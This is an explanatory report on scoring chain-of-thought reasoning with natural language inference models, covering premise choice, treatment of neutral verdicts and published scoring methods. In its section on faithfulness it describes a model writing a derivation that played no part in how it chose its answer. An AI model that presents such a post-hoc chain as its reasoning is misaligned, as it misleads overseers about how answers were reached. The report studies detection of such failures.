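# Grading chain-of-thought reasoning with natural language inference: from step probabilities to a chain score

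## What natural language inference is and how it is applied to a reasoning chain

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. Taking the premise as given, the judge decides whether it entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. Computer scientists have long used NLI to test how well programs handle the meaning of sentences. NLI is now also used to check text written by language models, because it takes little compute. This text includes chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it gives an answer. To grade a chain, an NLI model assigns each step a probability of entailment, contradiction and neutrality, and a formula combines the probabilities from all the steps into a single score. Several formulas are in use, and they can give the same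 chain very different scores.

### The three labels

Much of the modern work on the task goes back to a corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs. To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise, with these hypotheses:

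- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The caption mentions neither the dogs' age nor a stick.
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot run and sit at once.

The relation has a direction. Two dogs running through a field entail animals outdoors, but animals outdoors might be cows.

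Entailment in natural language inference is also looser than entailment in logic. In the standard definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy" and objects that it offers no standard for deciding whether an inference is correct. If most readers make the same mistake, the mistake becomes the correct label, and a model can score well by copying it. This is a more serious problem for a tool meant to find errors in reasoning than for one that labels inferences about photo captions.

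People do not always agree on which label a pair should get. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs. All five matched for 58.3% of the pairs, and about 2% had no majority label. Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The meaning of neutral is also disputed when the label is applied to reasoning steps.

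Labelling a pair of sentences is hard partly because it can be unclear whether they refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, and is neutral towards it otherwise. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by treating both sentences as descriptions of the same photograph. The steps in a chain of thought have no shared photograph, so a grader has to work out from the text alone what each "it" refers to.

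### From two texts to three probabilities

The usual NLI model is a cross-encoder, a neural network that processes the premise and the hypothesis together as one input. Its last layer produces three raw numbers, or logits, one for each label. These can be any size and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant 2.718... to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all three. With logits x, y and z for entailment, neutral and contradiction,

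e = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y) + exp(z)),

and n and c have the same denominator, with exp(y) and exp(z) on top. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa v3 base mnli*, the documentation page of one widely available NLI model, gives code that does exactly this and returns the labels in that order.

Suppose the logits are 3.1, −0.1 and −1.5. Their exponentials are about 22.20, 0.90 and 0.22, which add up to 23.33. Dividing each by this sum gives (e, n, c) = (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) after rounding. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave them unchanged. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here the entailment logit exceeds the contradiction logit by 4.6, and exp(4.6) is about 99, so the model's probability for entailment is about 99 times its probability for contradiction. This report later uses such logarithms, called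 log-odds, to add up evidence across steps.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) gives an example of what a probability of entailment can mean. The premises are that Sarah put on her running shoes, she stretched by the sidewalk, and the sun was setting. A model might give a probability of 0.85 that these entail the conclusion that she is going for an evening run. On this reading, the missing 0.15 reflects real ambiguity in the situation, but it could equally reflect a weakness of the model, and the two cannot be told apart from the number alone.

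Many scores use a single number per step, the signed step score e − c. It ranges from −1 for a step that the premise contradicts to +1 for one that it entails. This score cannot distinguish a step that is unrelated to the premise, with n close to 1, from a step for which the model splits its probability evenly between entailment and contradiction, because both score near 0.

Grading with natural language inference (NLI) is attractive because it takes little compute. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) took an off-the-shelf model trained on 885,242 premise–hypothesis pairs and used its entailment probability to mark 3,000 language model answers against reference answers. It agreed with human markers on 83.6% of them, the same rate as GPT-4o, a far larger model. Balamurali and Cheng warn that even their best version of the method, which adds a simple word-matching check, misses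 subtleties in partially correct and multi-step answers. A chain of thought has multiple steps and usually comes without a reference to compare it with, so the idea is to give the NLI model one step at a time and check it against text that is already available.

### The pipeline

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the material into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The query contains the question and any facts supplied with it; those facts are the source. The trace is the chain, and a step is one unit of it, usually a sentence. The chain score is the single final number, and computing it takes four operations.

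Applying NLI to a reasoning chain starts with splitting the chain into steps. Splitting at sentence boundaries or blank lines works, but Lee and Hockenmaier point out that models format their reasoning differently, so one model's step may contain three times as much as another's. A sentence such as "gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth" is awkward to use as a hypothesis because it contains its own premise. For this reason, *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) splits steps more finely. It breaks each sentence into separate claims, sorts them into premises and a conclusion, and then uses an NLI model to check whether the premises entail the conclusion.

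The next decision is which premise to use for each step. One part of the score in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each step with the one just before it. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a suite of automatic scores for reasoning chains, pairs each step with every source sentence and every earlier step, one at a time. (Its formulas use "hypothesis" for the whole chain, which can confuse readers who know the term from NLI.) Other methods join several sentences into one premise, since many inferences need two facts at once.

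The third operation is to run the NLI model on every premise–hypothesis pair to get the step probabilities. The fourth is to combine them into a chain score. Golovneva and colleagues, for instance, subtract the highest contradiction probability among all pairs from 1.

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) vary the general plan in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They split the chain at punctuation, use sets of earlier segments as premises, and have a large language model assign the labels. They add a fourth label, "implied", for support that falls short of entailment. Finally, they search backwards from each segment to check whether its support traces back to the source. A segment can look well supported by its neighbours and still fail because one of them has no support of its own. The method gives a verdict on each segment but no single score for the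 chain.

### A worked chain

We can compare the combining rules on one short example. The source reads: "All the museum's paintings were bought before 1950. The Harbour is a painting in the museum." The chain has four steps, with probabilities invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The premise for each step is the source plus all earlier steps.

| Step | Text | e | n | c | e − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
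| 1 | The Harbour was bought before 1950. | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 2 | The museum bought its first painting in 1931. | 0.02 | 0.979 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 3 | So The Harbour was bought between 1931 and 1950. | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 4 | It was bought in 1962. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −0.96 |

Step 1 follows from the two source sentences together, but from neither alone. Step 2 adds information that the source neither supports nor rules out, though it may be true and the model that wrote the chain may have learned it in training. Step 3 is a good inference from steps 1 and 2, so it scores well even though step 2 is unsupported. Step 4 conflicts with the source and with steps 1 and 3, provided "it" means the painting.

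### Four things a score might measure

"Good reasoning" can mean at least four different things, and NLI is directly relevant to two of them, so a high chain score does not show that the reasoning is good in every sense.

One is consistency, which means that the parts of the text can all be true together. The contradiction probability c is the natural measure of consistency, and the ROSCOE scores that use NLI rely on c alone. Consistency is easy to satisfy, since even a chain of unrelated remarks about paintings, ferries and the weather is consistent.

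Validity is stricter than consistency because it requires each step to follow from what came before. The entailment probability e measures this. Step 2 of the worked chain passes a consistency test but fails a validity test, and much of the disagreement between scoring methods comes from which test they apply to such steps. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some researchers use a weaker definition of validity, which only requires that a step not contradict earlier ones.

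If the source is true and every step strictly follows, the conclusion must be true. An NLI model checks only whether the steps follow, and only to the "most likely" standard of ordinary readers. If the museum had in fact bought The Harbour in 1975, step 1 would be false, but its entailment probability would still be 0.95 because the source would still entail it. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that, with their method, later segments may still pass as supported when an early premise is false and the rest follows coherently. Invalid reasoning with a correct answer is also common. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reach 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics problems. A score that tracks validity well should disagree with answer accuracy on problems like these, so a low correlation between the two is weak evidence against the score.

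The last is faithfulness to the process that produced the answer. A model might answer from a purchase date it recalls from its training data, then write a derivation that played no part in choosing the answer. Another model might reach the same answer by working through that derivation. If the two chains are word for word the same, any NLI model, however good, gives them identical scores because its only input is the text. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, treat faithfulness and validity as separate targets and argue that answer accuracy is not a substitute for either.

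Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" most often means logical consistency with the query and earlier steps, and only sometimes an accurate picture of the model's internal process. ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Step score measures how similar each step is to the closest sentence in the source, so a chain could score very well even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Somers' D

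Researchers test a chain score by comparing it with labels obtained separately. They may get these labels by planting errors in half of a set of chains, or by asking people to mark the faulty ones. They usually measure agreement with Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

If two sound chains score 0.9 and 0.6, and two chains with a planted error score 0.7 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a sound chain with a faulty one. The sound chain scores higher in three pairs (0.9 against 0.7, 0.9 against 0.2, and 0.6 against 0.2) and lower in one (0.6 against 0.7). Somers' D is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs whose labels differ, which here is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Random scores would give a value near 0. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. The sign depends on the coding,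 so labelling faulty chains 1 and sound ones 0 would turn this 0.5 into −0.5.

Golovneva and colleagues computed Somers' D with the Python library SciPy, which defines it as D(Y|X) = τ(X, Y)/τ(X, X), where X is the label, Y is the score and τ is Kendall's rank correlation. Dividing by τ(X, X) corrects for ties in the label. For example, four chains, two with each label, make six pairs, but two of those pairs have tied labels and so have no correct order. Plain Kendall's τ divides by all six, so even a score that orders the other four pairs correctly reaches only 4/6, or 0.67. Somers' D gives that score a 1. Somers' D is also asymmetric, so swapping the label and the score generally changes the result.

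D depends only on order, so a high value does not provide a threshold for separating good chains from bad. Golovneva and colleagues found this problem with one of their similarity scores. A threshold of about 0.95 identified chains with planted repetitions in one dataset but would have flagged nearly every chain in another, including the unaltered ones.

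## Which text counts as the premise for each step

The probabilities in the worked chain depend on one choice of premise, the source plus all earlier steps. Other choices give different verdicts, and step 3 ("So The Harbour was bought between 1931 and 1950") is a good test of them. Step 1 puts the purchase before 1950 but leaves 1900 open. Step 2 dates the museum's first purchase to 1931 but does not mention The Harbour. It takes both to fix both ends of the range. A careful reader would reach these verdicts:

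| Premise for step 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Either source sentence alone | Neutral |
| Both source sentences joined | Neutral |
| Step 1 alone | Neutral |
| Step 2 alone (the previous step) | Neutral |
| Steps 1 and 2 joined | Entailment |
| The source and steps 1 and 2 joined | Entailment |

Neither step 1 nor step 2 establishes that The Harbour is in the museum. Most readers would assume this without noticing, which is enough for entailment in NLI. Strict logical entailment would also require the second source sentence.

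### One sentence at a time

Golovneva and colleagues can reasonably test steps against single sentences because they look only for contradictions, so a neutral verdict doesn't lower the chain's score and step 3 passes. The same pairing would work badly with the entailment probability, because it would fail steps 1 and 3 along with most other steps that combine two facts, and such steps make up much of reasoning.

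Pairwise comparison can also miss contradictions. Suppose a chain consists only of the claim "The Harbour was bought in 1962". This conflicts with the source as a whole but with neither of its sentences alone, because one does not mention The Harbour and the other gives no date. In the worked chain, pairwise comparison catches the error in step 4 only because step 1 combines the two facts in one sentence. If a model makes the same error but skips that intermediate step, pairwise comparison misses it.

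Checking a step against each source sentence and each earlier step separately shows where a conflict lies. If the step contradicts a source sentence, it departs from the given facts, but if it contradicts an earlier step, the earlier step could be the wrong one. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) still relies on detecting contradictions between steps to test whether a trace is reliable instead of assuming it is.

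Using only the previous step as the premise takes even less computation, and it suits chains in which each step builds directly on the last. Step 3 doesn't build directly on step 2, so it is labeled neutral. The method also depends heavily on the order of the steps. If step 4 came straight after step 2, the premise would be "The museum bought its first painting in 1931" and the hypothesis "It was bought in 1962". Neither sentence identifies "it" as The Harbour, so the model could easily treat the error as a statement about another painting.

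Nandi and colleagues do the opposite in the part of their score that measures support from evidence, using only the evidence text as the premise for every step. Step 1 would pass this test because the premise now contains both source sentences. Step 3 would be neutral because 1931 does not appear in the source. This works well for finding claims that the source does not directly support, but it gives no credit for an inference drawn from an earlier inference.

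### All the earlier text at once

A premise that joins the source with all earlier steps contains every fact the step could properly use. It also needs only one run of the model per step, so N steps take N runs. Comparing each step separately with every source sentence and every earlier step takes T × N + N(N − 1)/2 runs, where T is the number of source sentences. The worked chain would need 14 runs instead of 4, and a chain of fifty steps with ten source sentences would need 1,725 instead of 50.

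Many cross-encoders accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 400 English words, for the premise and hypothesis combined, and a long chain of thought soon exceeds that. Common software then cuts off the end of the premise by default, which removes the most recent steps, often the ones the current step builds on. The NLI model still returns three probabilities that sum to 1, so the output doesn't show that part of the premise is missing. A grader can instead divide the premise into several windows and keep the highest entailment probability, but this brings back the pairwise problem whenever the facts needed fall in different windows.

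Errors in earlier steps can also make the joined premise contradict itself. In the worked chain, the joined premise after step 4 dates the same purchase both before 1950 and to 1962. If step 5 reads "So it was bought after 1950", it follows from step 4 but contradicts steps 1 and 3. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, which is no help in grading. An NLI model does not follow that rule, and it is hard to predict which of the conflicting sentences will most affect its output.

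### Premises inside the step

Many steps state their own reasons. Step 3 could have read, "Since the museum bought its first painting in 1931 and bought The Harbour before 1950, it bought The Harbour between 1931 and 1950." If the whole sentence is the hypothesis and the source is the premise, the verdict is neutral because the source does not support the 1931 date, even though the conclusion follows from the stated reasons. A single verdict therefore does not separate whether the reasons are established from whether the conclusion follows from them.

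ReCEval, the method of Prasad and colleagues, separates these questions by splitting each step into "reasoning content units". It does this with semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom for each verb in a sentence. The rewritten step 3 has two premise units (the first purchase in 1931, and the purchase of The Harbour before 1950) and one conclusion unit (the purchase between 1931 and 1950). ReCEval tests whether the premise units together entail the conclusion unit, and whether the conclusion unit contradicts the source or earlier conclusions.

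The check inside the step assumes that the step's stated reasons are true. For example, a step might read: "Since the museum bought all its seascapes in 1940, and The Harbour is a seascape, it bought The Harbour in 1940." The conclusion follows from the stated reasons and contradicts nothing in the source, so the step passes both checks even if the model invented the date. The check inside the step can't be applied to a bare assertion such as step 4, because it contains no premise units.

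Splitting more finely may separate a pronoun such as "it" from the noun it stands for. Splitting too coarsely hides errors. If steps 3 and 4 were combined, for example, a valid inference and a false date would receive a single verdict. Splitting also changes the number of steps, which affects any chain score that averages or multiplies the step scores.

### A chosen set of earlier steps

A grader can also select the earlier steps that the current one actually uses. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give this idea a formal definition. Let F(s | P) be 1 if someone could verify step s from the set of steps P alone, and 0 otherwise. P is the premise set for s if

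F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

A minimal premise set is sufficient for the step, and removing any member makes it insufficient. A step can have more than one such set, although the definition treats the set as unique. For example, "The Harbour was bought before 1960" follows from step 1 alone and also from step 3 alone, so it has two minimal premise sets.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways for a large language model to find a step's premises. In the joint method, the model saw all the earlier steps and listed the premises together, while in the pairwise method it judged each earlier step separately. On correct solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, GPT-4o had 89% precision and 94% recall with the joint method, compared with 75% and 99% with the pairwise method. Pairwise judging found slightly more of the true premises but added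 many false ones, often steps that the current step relied on only indirectly, through another step. On solutions with planted errors, pairwise judging had both lower precision and lower recall.

Recall matters more than precision when identifying a step's premises, because a missing premise can turn entailment into neutral, while an unnecessary one usually leaves a valid step verifiable. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, found 97.6% of the premises on GSM8K and 96.8% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The reference labels came from another language model, o1-preview. When Mukherjee and colleagues checked 71 of them by hand, they disagreed with four premise labels and five error labels.

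They then tested whether selected premises helped models to classify steps as correct, wrong in themselves, or wrong only because of an earlier error. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 68.5% with the full context to 79.8% with premises that it had selected itself. Llama 3.1 70B's results on GSM8K solutions with wrong answers show where such gains come from:

| Type of step | Full context | Selected premises |
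|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Wrong in itself | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Propagated error | 12.0% | 57.5% |

The shorter premise alone does not explain the large gain on propagated errors. With the full context, the model had to recognise propagated errors itself. With the shorter premise, a separate procedure followed the premise links backwards and automatically labelled any sound step that rested on a faulty one as a propagated error. The full-context prompt also asked about all the error types in one question, while the shorter-premise condition used separate questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the whole procedure than for the narrower claim that less context improves the verdicts.

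Selecting premises can also make grading less accurate. On correct MATH solutions, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B labelled 90.6% of the steps as correct with full context but only 51.0% with premises it had selected itself. Its recall for premises on MATH was 82%, so it may often have judged valid steps without the facts that supported them.

All the verifiers in these tests were large language models, so the experiments do not show whether short premises help small NLI models. Short premises should suit those models even better, since they fit within the input limit and look more like the training data. But if a large model has to read the whole chain to find the premises for every step, the grader loses much of the computational saving that made NLI attractive. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) nevertheless uses GPT-5 to find the minimal set of premises for each step. Its prompt counts the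 question as step 0, so that facts in the question can serve as premises.

Sometimes the earlier text neither entails nor contradicts a step. In that case, *VeriCoT* (2025), which checks steps with formal logic, has a language model propose extra premises from the supplied documents or from common sense, such as "a father is a parent". The program discards any that conflict with what it has already established and combines the rest. This fills ordinary gaps, but the new premises then have to be judged. For step 2 of the worked chain, a model could supply the museum's 1931 purchase as a fact, and the step would follow trivially.

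### The direction of inference

Step 3 entails step 1, because a purchase between 1931 and 1950 must have happened before 1950, but step 1 does not entail step 3. A grader that uses the later step as the premise will therefore find strong entailment, even though this does not support step 3. "The museum bought The Harbour on 3 May 1937" entails step 1 just as well, even if the model made up the date. Adding detail to a claim increases what it entails, so a grader that runs the comparison backwards can give invented detail a higher score.

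Contradiction is less sensitive to direction. If one statement rules out another, the second also rules out the first, although an NLI model may give somewhat different probabilities for the two orders.

A chain can also state a conclusion before the reasons for it. In an example from Golovneva and colleagues, GPT-3 is asked whether Shelley, who is visiting a city with a famous fish market, is likely to be near the Pacific Ocean that weekend. Its chain begins with the answer "No" and then gives its reasons. A grader that uses only earlier text as the premise cannot count those reasons as support for the answer. Allowing later sentences as premises would solve this, but it would also let two unsupported claims support each other, so the grader would have to check for circular support.

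### Comparing steps across chains

When a model answers the same question many times, or several models answer it together, comparing the resulting chains gives information that no choice of premise within a single chain can provide. Suppose one chain gives 1935 as the year the museum bought The Harbour, another gives 1947, and both conclude that the purchase came before 1950. Each chain may be consistent with the source and with itself, yet at least one of the dates is wrong.

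Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, look for conflicts of this kind in debates between three language model agents on medical questions. In one example, all three correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how it works. For each pair of agents that share the majority answer, the method compares every step of one agent's chain with every step of the other's. If the NLI model's contradiction probability exceeds a set threshold, the pair of steps scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the cosine similarity of the two steps' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The contradiction test comes first because embeddings capture negation poorly, so "the drug blocks the receptor" and "the drug does not block the receptor" can have very similar embeddings.

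Each step then keeps the score of its best match in the other chain, and the method averages these scores in both directions. By the published formula, a step counts towards the contradiction rate only if its best match scores −1. In practice, this means that it must contradict every step of the other chain, so the rate leaves out a step that contradicts some of them but not all.

On 499 questions from the MedThink-Bench dataset, debate reduced the rate at which agents contradicted each other from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the average similarity of their reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. The fall in contradictions is less certain than the fall in similarity, because the comparison excluded the 14.2% of questions that had no majority answer after debate. When Wang and Yang counted these as complete contradictions, the rate after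 debate rose to 18.8%, above the 16.1% for agents that had voted independently.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, compare a model's chain with a reference chain that people have selected as correct and well structured. Their Alignment Score never gives the NLI model a pair of steps from different chains. It runs the model on pairs within each chain and computes the entropy of each set of probabilities:

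H = −(e log₂ e + n log₂ n + c log₂ c).

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and about 1.58 when all three labels are equally likely. The method arranges the entropies for each chain in a matrix and divides each value above the diagonal by the sum of those values, which gives one list of proportions per chain. The two lists are compared using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and the score is 100 × (1 − divergence). The score measures whether uncertainty falls in the same places in both chains. This comparison requires a reference, so it can't be made from one chain alone.

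This score is a poor measure of validity. The probabilities (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.04, 0.95) both have an entropy of about 0.32, so replacing a confident entailment with an equally confident contradiction leaves the score unchanged. Dividing by the sum also removes the overall level of uncertainty. Entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 become the same proportions as entropies of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, so two such chains would score a perfect 100.

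The formula also conflicts with the reported scores for one-hop chains, which make a single inference. Wang and colleagues say that such a chain gives only one entropy value. One value divided by itself is 1, so the formula should give every one-hop chain 100. The reported averages for eight models are between 75 and 82, which suggests that the actual computation includes something the formula leaves out.

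Even so, the eight models' average scores correlated at 0.88 with their results on MATH. This correlation across models does not show that the score can be used to separate good chains from bad ones by the same model. A more direct test used the score to choose among several sampled chains for each question, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.57 percentage points over taking the majority answer. The prompts also contained a reference chain for the models to imitate, so a high score may partly reflect skill at copying a style.

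Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a comparison that does run NLI across chains. They sample several chains for one problem, keep those that reach the most common answer and break them into claims. The distance between claims a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − ½[p(a entails b) + p(b entails a)].

The method checks entailment in both directions because one direction only shows that one claim is at least as specific as the other. If "bought between 1931 and 1950" entails "bought before 1950" with probability 0.97, and the reverse has probability 0.05, the distance is 0.49. Two paraphrases would have a distance near 0. The method matches the claims of two chains in order, at the lowest total distance, and adds 1 for each unmatched claim. It then divides the total by the length of the longer chain,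 averages over all pairs of chains and subtracts the result from 1.

The result measures stability, which is how consistently a model repeats the same argument when it repeats the same answer. Shukla and colleagues have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results. They acknowledge that samples can agree because they contain the same misconception. Two sound proofs of one theorem may also have few claims in common, and would then count as unstable.

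Claims can be hard to compare out of context because a short answer may mean little without its question. "1947" and "The museum bought it in 1947" are equivalent answers to "When did the museum buy The Harbour?", but the number alone does not entail the sentence. Methods that compare whole answers usually address this by adding the question to the text before testing entailment in each direction, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes. Some methods then record only whether both tests succeed, while others keep the probabilities, which show whether a pair narrowly failed or did not match at all.

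## What a neutral verdict says about a step

Step 2 of the worked chain, "The museum bought its first painting in 1931", has a neutral probability of 0.979, which leaves open what kind of step it is. Steps of at least seven kinds come out neutral:

| Kind of step | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| True fact from outside | "The Second World War ended in 1945." | A reliable reference work |
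| Assumption | "Suppose The Harbour was the museum's first purchase." | Whether the conclusion still depends on it |
| Plan or remark | "Next, find the earliest possible date." | Nothing, since it makes no claim |
| Plausible inference | "The Harbour shows boats." | A look at the painting |
| Irrelevance | "Watercolours fade in sunlight." | Whether any later step uses it |
| Invention | "The museum paid £400 for The Harbour." | The museum's records |
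| Valid step, badly chosen premise | Step 3, judged against step 2 alone | A better premise |

The kinds overlap. The step about watercolours fading in sunlight is true as well as irrelevant, and an invented price could be right by luck. Step 2 is either an outside fact or an invention, depending on whether the museum really started buying in 1931 or the model made the date up. The wording is the same either way, so the NLI model returns the same three probabilities, and no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

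Some good chains need neutral steps. Golovneva and colleagues define a hallucination as information that the problem does not provide and that is irrelevant or wrong, so outside facts that are relevant and right do not count. They also treat missing general knowledge, such as "all ducks are birds", as an error when a chain needs it. Their hallucination score, which uses text similarity instead of NLI, therefore compares each step with both the source and a reference chain, and penalises only steps that resemble neither. This protects useful background knowledge only if someone has written a reference chain that includes the same fact.

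### Sharing out the neutral probability

Suppose that a fraction q of the steps an NLI model finds neutral are in fact acceptable. A natural score for a step is then e + qn, which is the entailment probability plus that share of the neutral probability. Four common formulas all have this form and differ only in q:

| Treatment of neutral | Formula | q | Score for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | e | 0 | 0.02 |
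| Harmless | 1 − c | 1 | 0.999 |
| Midpoint | (e − c + 1)/2 | ½ | 0.51 |
| Divided out | e/(e + c) | e/(e + c) | 0.95 |

The second row follows because the three probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − c = e + n. The third is the signed step score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and replacing the 1 with e + n + c gives e + n/2. The last formula splits the neutral probability between entailment and contradiction in proportion to their probabilities.

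Prasad and colleagues count a neutral verdict as a failure when they test whether the reasons stated inside a step entail its conclusion, because a conclusion that its own reasons don't support may contain a hallucination. That makes sense here, since a writer who says "A, so B" has offered A as enough for B. Step 2 states no reasons, so they would check it only for contradiction. It would pass, because that check accepts neutral verdicts.

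A grader that applies e to every step, using the earlier text as the premise, will fail steps that state outside facts, assumptions or plans, as well as steps that are made up. It can also penalise a chain for being explicit. Suppose a source says that the museum bought The Harbour in the year the Second World War ended. Most readers would accept "The museum bought it in 1945" as entailed. A more careful chain would first add "The war ended in 1945", but on a strict reading that step is neutral, and so fails, because the source gives no date for the war.

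For steps that leave some of their premises unstated, Prasad and colleagues also offer a looser measure. It compares the probability that a language model assigns to the conclusion with and without the stated reasons:

log p(conclusion given the reasons) − log p(conclusion).

If the reasons raised the conclusion's probability from 0.02 to 0.10, the gain would be the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6. A step can have a positive gain even if the reasons don't strictly entail it. But reasons can also make a false conclusion easier to predict. Any sentence about The Harbour makes other sentences about it more likely, including one with the wrong date.

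Treating neutral as harmless has the opposite fault. A chain could include an invented price, seller and frame for The Harbour and still score near 1, as long as nothing in the text contradicted them. This is acceptable if the score is only meant to detect contradictions, as with the scores by Golovneva and colleagues.

The midpoint gives half credit to both plans and inventions, which is too low for a plan and too high for an invention. There is also no reason for q to be exactly a half. It might be close to 1 in a mathematical solution full of plans, while in a biography written from memory, most neutral sentences could be inventions. A grader could estimate q by manually checking a sample of neutral steps. If 80 out of 100 were acceptable, step 2 would score 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.979, or about 0.80. That would be a reasonable average for such steps, but still wrong for most individual steps.

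### Dividing neutral out

The fourth formula comes from a method for finding made-up facts. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, ask a language model the same question repeatedly, 20 extra times in their experiments, and use each new answer as a premise for every sentence of the original one. They then compute a contradiction score from two of the three logits:

exp(z) / (exp(x) + exp(z)),

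where x is the logit for entailment and z the logit for contradiction. The softmax denominator is the same for e and c, so it cancels, and the result equals c/(e + c). This is an error score, so a high value is bad. For step 2 it is 0.001/0.021, or 0.048, and subtracting it from 1 gives the 0.95 in the table above.

Because the formula depends only on the ratio of e to c, it doesn't matter how small they both are. Here are three sets of probabilities for a step that the NLI model confidently labels neutral:

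| (e, n, c) | e | 1 − c | (e − c + 1)/2 | e/(e + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.020, 0.979, 0.001) | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| (0.010, 0.980, 0.010) | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.001, 0.979, 0.020) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

No probability moves by more than 0.02, and the first three scores barely change. The last one falls from near-certain approval to near-certain rejection.

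The usual way of training NLI models gives little reason to trust such small differences. The standard loss for a training pair labeled neutral is −log n. Since n = 1 − (e + c), the loss depends only on the sum of e and c. Neutral examples therefore train the model to make that sum small, but not to split it between e and c in any particular way.

This may matter less in the setting Manakul and colleagues had in mind. When a model makes up a person's year of birth, it will probably make up a different one next time, so the new answers tend to contradict the sentence instead of being neutral towards it. Averaging over 20 answers also reduces some of the noise. A single reasoning chain usually has neither advantage. Step 2 gives the only date for the museum's first purchase, so the chain contains no other date that could contradict it. The scores that add up evidence across steps also use the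 ratio of e to c, expressed as log-odds.

Manakul and colleagues also tested a version that asks a language model whether the new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "No" scores 1, and any other reply scores 0.5. If the new answer doesn't address the sentence, the correct reply is "No", so a neutral case gets the worst score, 1.

Later software does not always keep the original formula. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a version of the NLI method that computes c over all three classes, so a neutral verdict again gives a low error score. For the bottom row of the table, the original formula gives an error score of 0.95 and this version gives 0.02. Results published under the name SelfCheckGPT-NLI may therefore use either of two quite different scores.

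### A fourth label for weaker support

A grader can try to split the neutral class instead of choosing a value for q, as Kohli and colleagues do with their "implied" label. They argue that the usual three labels often treat plausible but unproven steps as neutral, even though open-ended questions mainly call for plausible inference. "The Harbour shows boats" would move from neutral to implied, because the title suggests it. Step 2 would stay neutral, since nothing in the source suggests 1931.

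If i is the probability of the new label, "implied", a numerical score could be e + wi, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Kohli and colleagues don't have to choose w, because their backward search uses the labels rather than their probabilities. The search counts both "entailment" and "implied" as support, but not "neutral".

Kohli and colleagues build on *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025), which uses "implied" in a different sense. There, an implied entailment is still a full entailment, but the reader has to do some extra thinking to see it, such as logical reasoning or drawing on knowledge of the world. In one example, Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies, "I am too tired." It is implied that Sophie would prefer not to go, and neutral that the party will take place outside. Kohli and colleagues instead use "implied" for some cases that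 would otherwise be neutral. Step 3 of the worked chain, which combines two dates, would arguably be implied for Havaldar and colleagues and entailed for Kohli and colleagues.

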